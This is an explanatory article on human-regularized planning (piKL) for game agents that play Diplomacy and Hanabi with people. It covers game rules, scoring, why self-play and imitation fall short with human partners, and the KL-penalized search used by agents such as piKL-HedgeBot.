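# Human-regularized planning in Diplomacy and Hanabi agents built to play with people

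## The two games and the basic terms

Human-regularized planning is a method for building game-playing agents that have to get along with human partners. The agent looks ahead for moves that lead to a good score, but is penalized for departing from a model of human play trained on records of past games. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced the method as piKL. Researchers at Meta AI have since built three agents around it. Diplodocus, from *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), plays the board game Diplomacy without messages between the players. CICERO, from *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), plays the same game and negotiates in English. piKL3, from *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search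 and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), plays the card game Hanabi and was paired with human strangers and with experts.

### Diplomacy

Allan Calhamer created Diplomacy in 1954. Seven players each take a European power (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) on a map of 75 regions, 34 of which contain supply centers. A player who controls 18 centers, a majority, wins outright. Play begins in 1901, and everyone starts with three or four centers and one unit, an army or a fleet, for each center. Each year has a spring turn and a fall turn. In winter, players with more centers than units may build, and those with more units than centers must disband the excess.

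Each turn, every player writes one order for each of their units. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighboring region, support another unit's hold or move, or (if it is a fleet) convoy an army across water. All players reveal their orders at the same time, and there are no dice. Since every unit has the same strength and a region has room for only one, support decides most contests. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich to the same place. The two armies bounce, meaning neither enters. If France also orders its army in Marseille to support the move, it has two units against one and gets in. But if Italy attacks Marseille from Piedmont, it cuts that support and the armies from Paris and Munich bounce, so Germany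 needs Italy's help to keep France out.

A unit may also support another player's unit, and much of the bargaining is about such support. In full-press Diplomacy (players call messages "press"), each pair of players can talk privately before submitting orders. The *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) list planned orders, truces, promises about later turns and speculation about third parties among the usual topics. Agreements are not binding, so a player can promise to support a partner's move to Bulgaria and then write a different order. The partner finds out only when everyone's orders are revealed.

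No-press Diplomacy has the same rules but no messages. Players still communicate a little through their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes some of the signals: players propose an alliance with an unrequested support order, declare war by massing units on a border, and propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland. Some sites also accept impossible orders, which players use as signals. For example, Russia can order a unit in St. Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London. The order does nothing on the board, but France may take the hint and attack England.

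A Diplomacy player can have as many as 17 units on the board, and Paquette and colleagues put the average number of orders available to a unit at 26. Anthony and colleagues estimate that there are between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>64</sup> legal combinations of orders per turn, compared with fewer than 100 legal moves in a chess position. No program can list them all, so Diplomacy agents consider a short list of candidate moves, usually drawn from a network trained to play.

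Outright wins are the minority. In the roughly 156,000 human games that Paquette and colleagues collected, about 60% ended in a draw, often because the other players joined forces to stop a leader short of 18 centers. Researchers therefore need a way to score unfinished business, and most of the work on these agents uses sum-of-squares scoring. A player with $C_i$ centers receives the share

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

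where the sum runs over all players. An outright winner receives 100% and everyone else nothing. The alternative that Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, describe is draw-size scoring, which splits the point equally among the survivors. For a game that ends with three powers left, the two systems give:

| Centers | Square | Sum-of-squares share | Draw-size share |
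|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 289 | 66.0% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 100 | 22.8% | 33.3% |
| 7 | 49 | 11.2% | 33.3% |

One more center would have taken the leader from 66.0% to 100%. A player's share also depends on how the other centers are divided among rivals. Ten centers are worth 22.8% here but would be worth 34.2% if three other players held eight each. A player can therefore gain when a leader loses centers, even without capturing any.

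The shares in a game add up to 100%, so the average over the seven seats is always 1/7, or about 14.3%, which is the baseline for every Diplomacy result. For example, Gray and colleagues entered their agent SearchBot anonymously in 116 no-press games on webdiplomacy.net and report an average of 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The six people at each table must then have averaged about 12.2%. The host of each game chose the scoring system, so these averages combine results from different systems. Tests without people usually seat one copy of an agent with six copies of another, and a score of 14.3% again means the two agents did equally well.

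### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players, who can see each other's cards but not their own. Together they try to build five stacks, one for each color, in order from 1 to 5. The piKL3 experiments use the two-player version, with five cards in each hand. The 50-card deck has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in each color, so discarding a 5 makes a perfect score impossible.

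On each turn in Hanabi, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player names a color or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches it. This uses one of the team's eight information tokens. A player who discards draws a new card and wins back a token for the team. A player who plays a card puts it on the table in the hope that it is the next one in its color. A successful play scores a point, and completing a color's stack also returns a token. After a failed play, the team loses one of its three lives. When the deck runs out, each player has one more turn. A perfect game scores 25.

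Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculated in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game with a perfect score. The team starts with eight hint tokens and can recover four useful ones by finishing stacks and at most 17 by discarding. Discards are limited because the players still hold at least ten of the 50 cards when the deck runs out, and even if they play two of those on their last turns, 23 others have already gone to the stacks. The color and rank of all 25 played cards matter, and the literal content of 29 hints cannot convey that much information.

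People get around this by reading intentions into hints. Suppose no red card has been played yet, and a player points out the single red card in the partner's hand. The hint doesn't reveal the card's rank. But hint tokens are scarce, and there was little reason to use one on a card that isn't useful yet, so the partner infers that it is the red 1 and plays it. This inference is safe only if both players read hints in the same way. Their shared reading is a convention, meaning one of several workable ways to coordinate, which each player follows expecting the others to do the same.

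Under the published rules, and in the tests of piKL3, a team that loses its third life scores zero, however many points it had. Much of the earlier research let the team keep its points. A team that reaches 22 in one game and then loses its last life at 18 in the next averages 11 under the strict rule and 20 under the lenient one. Hu and colleagues therefore do not compare their results directly with an earlier test of an agent playing with people, which used the lenient rule.

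### From pure conflict to pure cooperation

Games differ in how much the players' interests coincide. Chess, Go and two-player poker are purely competitive. They are called two-player zero-sum games because whatever helps one player hurts the other. Hanabi is purely cooperative, with one score for the whole team. Gray and colleagues note that earlier large-scale successes of game-playing programs had come in settings that were either purely competitive or purely cooperative.

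Diplomacy lies between them. Several of the papers also call it a zero-sum game, which is true in the sense that the seven shares always add up to the same total, but any two players can still gain together. In the game above, with 17, 10 and 7 centers, suppose the two weaker powers cooperate and win three centers from the leader, making the position 14, 12 and 8. The player with ten centers goes from 22.8% to 35.6%, the player with seven goes from 11.2% to 15.8%, and only the leader loses. Next year the same two may have good reason to fight each other. Settings like this, where interests partly agree and partly clash, are called mixed-motive.

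Whether players can cooperate in Diplomacy depends on the number of players as much as on the rules. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) includes experiments on a variant with only France and Austria, using the same map and victory condition. With only two players, no alliances are possible and the game becomes purely competitive, like chess, although each turn still has an enormous number of possible moves.

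### Policies, values and search

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The probabilities matter most in Diplomacy. Because players give orders simultaneously, a player who always does the same thing in the same position is easy to exploit, so a good policy often has to randomize among actions.

One way to obtain a policy is behavioral cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict the moves people made in recorded games and the agent plays according to those predictions. Paquette and colleagues trained a network called DipNet this way. On games it had not seen, DipNet correctly predicted 61.3% of the orders for individual units when given the player's preceding orders, and a player's complete set of orders 23.5% of the time.

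A value function is a learned estimate of the score a player can expect from a position. In the network that Gray and colleagues trained, the value function takes a board and outputs seven shares that add up to 100%. A position's value depends on how everyone plays afterward, so a value function always depends on an assumption about the players. They trained theirs on human games, which they argue is an advantage against human opponents.

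Search is calculation done during play, in addition to what the network has already learned. Later Diplomacy agents follow the pattern of SearchBot. On each turn, SearchBot takes the moves that the cloned policy rates most probable for each player, usually about five per unit. It estimates the value of a combination of moves by playing the game forward two or three movement phases with the cloned policy, then applying the value function to the resulting position. From these estimates it computes a policy for each player for the current turn, then plays its own part. Without search, the cloned network scored 20.2% against six copies of DipNet. Search raised the score dramatically, even with only two candidate moves.

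The right target for search depends on the assumptions made about the other players. If their policies are treated as fixed, the natural target is a best response, the policy that scores highest against them. In the Burgundy example, if Germany always holds in Munich, France's best response is to move into Burgundy without support and send the army in Marseille somewhere more useful. If Germany moves to Burgundy instead, the French army bounces. Anthony and colleagues write that a best response can be arbitrarily poor against any policies other than those it was computed against.

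A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. SearchBot approximates one by regret matching, a repeated calculation that shifts each player's probabilities toward the actions that would have done better than the current mix against the other players' sampled moves. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of these mixes converges to a Nash equilibrium. With seven players, it converges only to a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which no player would do better by committing to one action beforehand.

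In two-player zero-sum games such as chess, a player can rely on any equilibrium strategy. It guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, and two players who have prepared different equilibria lose nothing by the mismatch. Cooperative games lack these guarantees. Bard and colleagues describe an equilibrium of Hanabi in which nobody gives informative hints and everybody ignores the hints they receive. No player can do better by changing strategy alone, because the others would ignore a useful hint and their own hints carry no information.

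In self-play, an agent improves by playing copies of itself. Typically, a search finds somewhat better moves than the agent's network would choose alone, the network learns to imitate those moves and predict the results, and the cycle repeats. In balanced two-player zero-sum games, certain self-play algorithms converge to a policy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee does not extend to games in which an agent needs partners who have their own habits.

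### Measuring the distance from human play

To penalize an agent for leaving human play, a designer needs a number for how far it has gone. The agents use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write $\tau$ for the anchor policy, which is the cloned human policy that serves as the reference point, and $\pi$ for the policy the agent is considering. Then

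$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\tau$ is the average of $\log(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ over actions $a$, weighted by their probabilities under $\pi$.

Suppose a unit has three options, and people in its position support their ally 60% of the time, hold 30% of the time and attack the ally 10% of the time. The agent is considering a much more aggressive mix:

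| Order | Anchor policy | Agent's policy | Logarithm of the ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the ally | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.099 | −0.220 |
| Hold | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack the ally | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.609 | 0.805 |

The contributions add up to 0.585. A single row can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. In piKL, the agent multiplies this total by a weight called lambda and subtracts the result from its expected score.

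Small departures produce little divergence. If the agent moves ten percentage points from support to attack, for a mix of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.047. The mix in the table moves four times as much probability and has about twelve times the divergence. The order of the policies also matters. Swapping $\pi$ and $\tau$ gives 0.498 for the figures in the table. Bakhtin, Wu and their co-authors put the agent's policy first, so the average is weighted by the agent's probabilities, not people's.

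An agent that always supports its ally has a penalty of 0.51, less than the aggressive mix, even though people in that position support only 60% of the time. An agent that always attacks has a penalty of 2.30. The penalty is therefore small for an agent that always plays the most common human move and large for one that favors a rare move. It is infinite for any move that has zero probability under the anchor policy, so the agent never plays such a move.

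## Why neither self-play nor imitation is enough with human partners

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best people at chess, Go and two-player poker. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that it does not carry over to games in which an agent also has to cooperate with people:

1. In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play converges to a policy that does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is.
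2. A game that involves cooperation has many conventions that work.
3. People use only a few of them.
4. Self-play can therefore settle on a convention that no person uses, and unlimited computing power does not prevent this.

The obvious alternative is to copy people, which has weaknesses of its own.

### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* gives a small zero-sum game of a kind that often comes up within a Diplomacy turn. Two players choose at the same time. These are the row player's results:

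| | Column player chooses $b_1$ | Column player chooses $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses $a_1$ | −1 | 2 |
| Row player chooses $a_2$ | 1 | −3 |

If the row player chooses $a_1$ with probability $p$, the average result is $1 - 2p$ against $b_1$ and $5p - 3$ against $b_2$. At $p = 4/7$ both are −1/7, so the row player gets −1/7 on average whatever the column player does. Any other $p$ makes one of the two results worse. The column player can hold the row player to an average of −1/7 by choosing $b_1$ with probability 5/7. The minimax value of the game is therefore −1/7.

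This game slightly favors the column player. If the players swap seats after every round, each can guarantee an average of zero, which is what "does not lose on average" means in a balanced game. An opponent with odd habits can do no better than a perfect one.

Self-play finds such a policy because each copy of the agent learns to exploit the other's mistakes. If one copy chooses $a_1$ too often, the other does better by choosing $b_1$, which in turn makes $a_2$ more attractive to the first. With an algorithm such as regret matching, the average of these shifting policies converges to the equilibrium.

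This depends on the players' interests being exactly opposed. The agent's copy looks for its own best reply, which is then also the worst reply for the agent, so self-play prepares the agent for the worst case. In a cooperative game, self-play instead trains the agent with an ideal partner that shares all its habits.

Self-play can handle cooperation when the teammates are copies of the same agent. Bakhtin and colleagues treat the video game Dota 2, in which two teams compete, as equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game because teammates share all their information. Problems arise when one of the teammates is a person.

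### What makes something a convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard definition in *Convention* (1969). Take a situation that keeps recurring in some population, such as two drivers meeting on a narrow road. A regularity in how people behave there is a convention if the following is true in almost every instance, and if it is common knowledge that it is true (everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on):

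- Almost everyone conforms to the regularity.
- Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform.
- Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
- Almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, provided that almost everyone else does.
- There is an alternative regularity, incompatible with this one, which almost everyone would want any one more person to follow if almost everyone else followed it.

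Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would do just as well if everyone did it.

The rules of Hanabi require a color hint to point out every card of that color. Reading a hint about a single red card as a request to play it is a convention, which players can ignore without breaking the rules. Another pair of players could use the same hint to mean "don't discard this".

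A convention also differs from an ordinary best move because following it is best only if the partner follows it too. By contrast, a player who wants a perfect score should not discard a 5, whatever the partners have agreed. One way to identify a convention is to ask whether the players would do about as well if they all switched to something else at the same moment.

Lewis's definition of a convention fits Hanabi well but Diplomacy only loosely, because allies in Diplomacy do not have the same preferences. France and Italy may both want to drive Germany out of a center, but each would rather move in while the other supports. Diplomacy researchers still speak of conventions when cooperation works only if players expect the same thing. Even a simple joint attack has several solutions, because a support order must exactly match the order it supports, either ally can be the one to move, and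 they may have more than one region to attack.

People seem to use only a small part of the possible ways to communicate and play. Language is the clearest example Bakhtin and colleagues give, since an agent that learned to exchange messages purely by playing with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Hu and colleagues write that the expert Hanabi community has converged on a few well-known sets of conventions.

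### An agent that scores 1 with its copy and 0 with a person

Suppose two players each choose A or B without talking. Both score 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that people in a given population always choose A.

An agent that starts out choosing A with probability $p$ scores $p$ on average with its copy when it plays A, and $1 - p$ when it plays B. If $p$ is 0.51, A does slightly better, so training makes A more likely, which makes A better still, and the agent ends up always choosing A. If $p$ is 0.49, the same process leads to B. With random starting points, half of all training runs end at each:

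| | Score with its copy | Score with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that settled on A | 1 | 1 |
| Agent that settled on B | 1 | 0 |

A designer cannot tell these agents apart from self-play scores alone. More training makes the second agent more likely to choose B. If a game has ten independent choices like this one, a training run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching people on all of them.

Suppose the conventions are not equally good, and agreeing on B scores 1.1 instead of 1. Self-play now ends at B from any starting point below about 0.52. An algorithm that finds the highest possible self-play score always chooses B, so it scores 0 with every person it meets.

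If the game repeats, the players can recover from a mismatch, because a sensible player would try A after one failure. But an agent trained with copies that already agree with it gets no practice in recovering. Mismatches also do more harm in real games, where a misread Hanabi hint can lose the team a life and an unmatched support in Diplomacy can lose a player a center.

### Six-player poker and DORA

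The guarantee for self-play in two-player games does not hold with three or more players, but self-play has still worked in six-player poker. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm trained the agent in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) by self-play without human games, and it beat professionals. Bakhtin and colleagues mention this exception and describe the game as highly adversarial. Poker players have little to gain from helping each other, and the rules forbid teaming up, so an agent has few conventions to get wrong.

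Diplomacy offers a cleaner comparison, because the same program can play it with two players or with seven. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* introduces DORA (short for Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration), which uses no human games at all. DORA has a value network and a proposal network, which suggests moves. Training repeats four steps:

1. For each player, DORA samples 250 moves from the proposal network and keeps the 50 most probable.
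2. It runs regret matching on these candidates to find an approximate equilibrium, using the value network to score the positions one turn ahead.
3. Each player moves according to that equilibrium, except that it usually has a 10% chance of picking a random candidate instead.
4. The value network learns to predict the equilibrium's value, and the proposal network learns to predict its probabilities.

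If the proposal network overlooks a good move, this loop may never find it. In one game against a person, an early version of the agent, playing France, had an army in Tyrolia, next to Austrian centers, and rated its position highly. Only two of Austria's more than four million legal sets of orders would dislodge the army and block its escape to the east, but human players soon found them.

The "double oracle" part of DORA addresses this by adding new candidate moves during training. It takes a likely move, picks a location on the map, and randomly changes the orders of the player's units around it. From a pool of 1,000 such variations, it finds the one that does best against the current equilibrium. If the improvement is large enough, it adds that variation to the candidates and recomputes the equilibrium. The final proposal network suggested Austria's winning reply without any extra search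 during play.

The paper also proves that an idealized version of the algorithm converges to the minimax values in two-player zero-sum games. This version stores a separate value for each position, considers every legal move, visits every position infinitely often and gradually lowers its learning rate. Diplomacy is far too large for that, so the proof is a reason for optimism about DORA but doesn't guarantee that it converges.

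DORA's developers invited top players from webdiplomacy.net to play it in the version of Diplomacy with only France and Austria. Five accepted, ranked 1st, 8th, 16th, 22nd and 29th at this variant, and they could practice against the agent as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73% in its 13 as France, the harder side. Its average over all 26 games was 87%, or 78% after subtracting an estimate of the luck in its random choices. None of the five had a winning record against it. The sample is small, but the margin is large.

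However, DORA was not close to unbeatable. Its developers trained another program solely to defeat a fixed copy of DORA, and it won 85.8% of its games even when DORA used its double-oracle search during play. An agent can be far from minimax play and still beat the best people if they need more than a few practice games to find its weaknesses.

The developers then trained DORA on the full seven-player game, again from scratch. They compared it with SearchBot and with an agent they called HumanDNVI-NPU, which used similar training but started from networks trained on human games. Each score below is for one agent against six copies of another, where 14.3% is an even result:

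| Lone agent | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A lone SearchBot among six DORAs is nearly eliminated, but a lone DORA among six SearchBots does worse than average. Against six copies of DipNet, the early cloned network, DORA scored 22.8%, slightly below the 23.4% of a newer cloned network that used neither search nor self-play, and far below SearchBot's 49.4%.

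Weak training alone does not seem to explain DORA's poor results. The developers did use a smaller network to save computing time, because a seven-player game is four to five times longer than a two-player one. But they also trained a second DORA in the same way from a different random start. The first scored 7.5% against six copies of the second, and the second scored 3.2% against six copies of the first. If one run had simply been stronger, it should have scored more than an equal share, 14.3%, among copies of the weaker one. The developers conclude that the two runs may have converged to different equilibria, as in the matching game. The scores do not show how much of the loss comes from mismatched conventions and how much from bad judgment in positions that never arose in self-play. Either way, training with copies had not prepared the agents for unfamiliar players, including people,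 among whom DORA averaged 13% in a later tournament.

### What a clone learns

Behavioral cloning learns human conventions, so a clone won't invent its own. But its training records come from many people, who may not all play alike. Suppose that in the matching game 60% of people belong to a club that always plays A, and 40% to a club that always plays B. Within each club, everyone scores 1. A clone trained on records from both clubs plays A 60% of the time, which no member of either club does, so it scores 0.6 with the first club and 0.4 with the second. If the designer makes it always take the most probable move, it scores 1 with the first club and 0 with the second. In a longer game, a good clone can partly work out which club its partner belongs to, but only as it sees more of the partner's moves.

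Averaging over many players can also help an imitation model. Each of the Maia chess networks was trained on games from the website Lichess between players within a narrow band of ratings. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, the weakest Maia networks appear to beat the players they imitate when they mostly choose their most probable moves. Weak players make different mistakes, and the most common move in a position is often reasonable.

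The advantage disappears with stronger players. Each successive Maia network improves by much less than the players it copies, and the strongest, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, seems to play clearly below that level. The exception is bullet chess, where players have so little time that they rely mostly on intuition. This fits the view that clones lack planning, since a network that outputs a move directly can copy the result of a quick judgment more easily than that of a long calculation. Clones also fall short in Go, where those trained on top players' games have not got past the middle expert ranks on online servers.

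Another drawback of training a clone to predict moves is that it penalizes a wrong prediction in the same way whether the mistake is harmless or loses the game. In Diplomacy, one wrong order can also spoil several right ones, because a support achieves nothing if the unit it is meant to help goes somewhere else. Paquette and colleagues found that DipNet, which chooses orders one unit at a time, predicted 40.3% of support orders correctly for the first unit in its sequence and 32.2% for the sixteenth.

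*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* measures how much planning helps in Diplomacy. In games with players drawn at random from a pool of eight agents, a cloned policy averaged 7.9%. An agent that added one turn of search with regret matching to the same cloned networks averaged 31.3%.

A clone trained on games by players of mixed skill can outscore them on average and still be a poor model of the good ones. Hu and colleagues trained a Hanabi clone on about 235,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena, without filtering out weak players. The average score in those games was 15.88, while the clone averaged 19.72 with a copy of itself. Hu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the clone always taking its most probable move, which removes many scattered errors. The clone also had a partner with identical habits, which most of the people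 in the records did not.

### Training against a clone

A clone might be more useful as a training partner. The designer fixes the clone's policy and uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on the score) to find a best response to it. Since the clone never changes, the agent can treat it as part of the environment, like the deck of cards. This would be the ideal method if the clone modeled people perfectly, but with an imperfect clone the agent learns whatever raises the score, including strategies that work only because the clone is wrong about how people play.

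Suppose an ordinary hint leads to an average score of 20 with both the clone and people. The agent also tries dozens of strange moves that hardly anyone makes. The clone has seen almost no examples of them, so its replies are close to arbitrary, and by luck one of these moves leads to a score of 20.5. Training picks that move, even though it leads to a score of 12 with people, who don't understand it. The more moves the agent tries, the more likely it is to find a flaw like this in the clone. Hu and colleagues add that people may respond to such a partner by abandoning their usual play, or by quitting because the partner seems to make no sense.

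Their own experiment gives some evidence for this. The best response they trained against their Hanabi clone scored 23.19 with it, 3.5 points more than the clone scored with itself. They suspect that the agent had overfitted by learning the quirks of its training partner. An agent they trained with much stronger human-like partners reached about the same score, 23 to 23.3, and it would be surprising if a best response could do as well with the weaker partner without overfitting. However, a good player should raise the score of a mediocre partner, so the high score alone doesn't prove overfitting.

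In Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a similar agent, BRBot, by having one player maximize its score while the other six followed the clone. It did fairly well in games with people, averaging 23%. Three expert players reviewed its games without knowing which agent was playing, and all three criticized how it cooperated. One praised some of its signals but found it too eager, because it offered support to everyone at once and then attacked when it had an opening. The other two rated its cooperation poor because many of its support orders made no sense. One possible explanation is that clones are easier to win over than people, but the reviews can't establish the cause.

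Training against a clone also makes the agent misjudge positions. Diplomacy players often stop a leader with a stalemate line, a row of units that the leader cannot break through as long as the defenders keep giving the right orders. Because clones blunder more often than good players, a value function trained on games with them underestimates the defenders' chances of holding the line. Bakhtin and colleagues give this as one reason to train with partners that make fewer mistakes.

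### Starting self-play from a clone

Another possibility is to begin with the clone, so that the agent knows human conventions, and then improve it by self-play. Paquette and colleagues tried this in 2019. They took DipNet and trained it against copies of itself, rewarding it for gaining centers and for its final result. To see what happened to cooperation, they counted how often a power used its support orders to help another power, and how often the attack or defense would have failed without that help:

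| Games between | Share of supports given to another power | Share of those that made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| People, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| Clones | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| Clones after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

After self-play, the agents offered each other more support, but the share of it that was useful fell by almost half. Multiplying the two columns gives about 11 useful supports for other powers per 1,000 support orders among people, 8 among clones and 5 after self-play.

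The results Paquette and colleagues report do not clearly show that self-play made the agent weaker among imitators, which is how Bakhtin and colleagues later summarized this experiment. One self-play agent won 14.0% of its games outright against six clones, while one clone won 6.2% against six self-play agents. Since some games end in draws, seven equal players would each win a little less than 14.3% outright, so the self-play agent did about as well as an equal player would. The agents' cooperation with each other did get worse.

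The DORA experiments contain stronger evidence that the starting point matters. HumanDNVI-NPU scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, more than three times as much as DORA, and did badly among DORAs. Starting from human play led self-play to an equilibrium much closer to the human one. To find out how long this lasted, the developers tested several versions after different amounts of self-play training. In all of them, the initial networks came from human games. The versions differed in whether the moves under consideration came from the original human-trained network or from the one that self-play was updating. These are their scores against six SearchBots:

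| Source of candidate moves | After 50,000 updates | After 100,000 | After 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated network throughout | – | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| Human-trained network in training, updated network in play (HumanDNVI-NPU) | 36.3% | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| Human-trained network throughout | 25.7% | 25.0% | 22.9% |

The standard errors are about two points, so the declines in the first and last rows could be chance, but the middle row's decline from 36.3% to 28.4% probably is not. The version that let self-play change its candidate moves during training did much worse than the version that kept the human moves, although a network that had learned from self-play was useful after training ended. The best agent was the one whose training the developers stopped early.

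The drift happens because the copies change together. If the agent finds a slightly better way to coordinate, its copies adopt it at the same time, so self-play never reveals that a human partner could not follow the change. Many such steps can take the agent far from how it first played. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* reports that HumanDNVI-NPU's top choice matched the human order 37.8% of the time, compared with 29.1% for DORA.

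Anthony and colleagues modified self-play to reduce this drift. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the resulting agent was stronger than a pure clone but weaker than agents that search.

In 2019, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich proposed observationally augmented self-play, which rewards an agent both for its self-play score and for predicting a sample of recorded human decisions. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes the effect as a larger "basin of attraction", meaning the set of starting points from which self-play reaches the existing convention. In the matching game, suppose imitation adds a bonus of 0.4 for playing A. Training then leads to A whenever $p + 0.4 > 1 - p$, so the starting probability $p$ of playing A only has to exceed 0.3 instead of 0.5. Hu and colleagues doubt that the method can model partners of very different skill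 when the data combine many kinds of players.

SearchBot considers only moves that its human-trained policy rates as likely, and HumanDNVI-NPU does the same during training. Among these moves, neither agent's search accounts for how likely people are to play each one. When two moves have nearly the same expected score, the search can choose one that people play in one of every hundred games over one that they play in ninety.

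## Planning with a penalty for departing from human play

piKL takes account of how people play when it compares moves, and not only when it lists candidates. Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues introduced it in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* and tested it in four games. In chess and Go they used ordinary tree search, which already contains a similar penalty, and tuned its strength. For no-press Diplomacy they wrote a new algorithm, and for Hanabi they added the penalty to an existing search method.

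### The objective and its solution

Each player $i$ in piKL maximizes

$$\mathcal{U}_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \parallel \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the player's expected score, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies, $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy and $\lambda_i$ is zero or more.

Suppose for now that the other players' policies are fixed. Each action $a$ then has a definite expected score $Q(a)$, and the player has to choose the probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximize

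$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

Adding a little probability to action $a$ changes this total at the rate $Q(a) - \lambda \ln(\pi(a)/\tau(a)) - \lambda$. At the best policy the rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise the player could gain by moving probability from an action with a low rate to one with a high rate. So $Q(a) - \lambda \ln(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ equals some constant for all actions. Solving for $\pi(a)$, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

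$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

The agent starts from the human probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the action's expected score, and rescales them to sum to one. This policy maximizes the penalized objective, and any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from this one.

Lambda has the same unit as the score. If one action scores $\lambda$ higher than another, the agent's odds of choosing it over the other are $e \approx 2.72$ times the human odds. If two actions score the same, the agent keeps the human odds, so it seldom picks a rare move over an equally good common one.

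Suppose people play one move 70% of the time, a second 25% and a third 5%, with expected scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 respectively.

| Lambda | Common move | Occasional move | Rare move | Expected score | KL divergence from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (anchor policy) | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.266 | 0.059 | 0.138 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.181 | 0.252 |
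| 0.01 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | 0.300 | 2.99 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the differences in score are too small to matter, and at $\lambda = 0.01$ the agent almost ignores human habits. The common move is the most probable when $\lambda$ is above about 0.097, the occasional move when it is between 0.062 and 0.097, and the rare move when it is lower.

Other researchers had already used KL penalties toward cloned policies. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, was trained with such a penalty to help it explore and to keep its strategies diverse. Jacob and colleagues apply the penalty during play, to keep the agent's play close to human play.

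### Simultaneous moves

In Diplomacy, $Q(a)$ depends on the orders the other six players write on the same turn, and their best orders depend on everyone else's. piKL-hedge works out all seven policies together. It extends hedge, an older relative of regret matching that gives each action a probability growing exponentially with how well the action would have done so far. The Diplomacy agent built on it, piKL-HedgeBot, goes through these steps on every turn:

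1. For each power, it takes up to 30 of the most probable sets of orders under the cloned policy.
2. Each power starts with a flattened version of the anchor policy over its own candidates.
3. Each power draws one set of orders from its current policy.
4. For every candidate of every power, the program looks up what that candidate would have scored against the orders the other six just drew. A value network trained on human games scores the resulting position. The average of these results over all iterations so far is $Q^t(a)$.
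5. Each power recomputes its policy from the new averages.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, 512 times in all. The agent then draws its real orders from the average of its own 512 policies.

In the notation of Bakhtin and colleagues, step 5 sets

$$\pi^{t}(a) \propto \exp\left\{\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \ln \tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a temperature that shrinks as the iterations go on. Early on it is large, which spreads probability over many candidates so that the search tries them all. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the solution derived above. With $\lambda = 0$ it is plain hedge.

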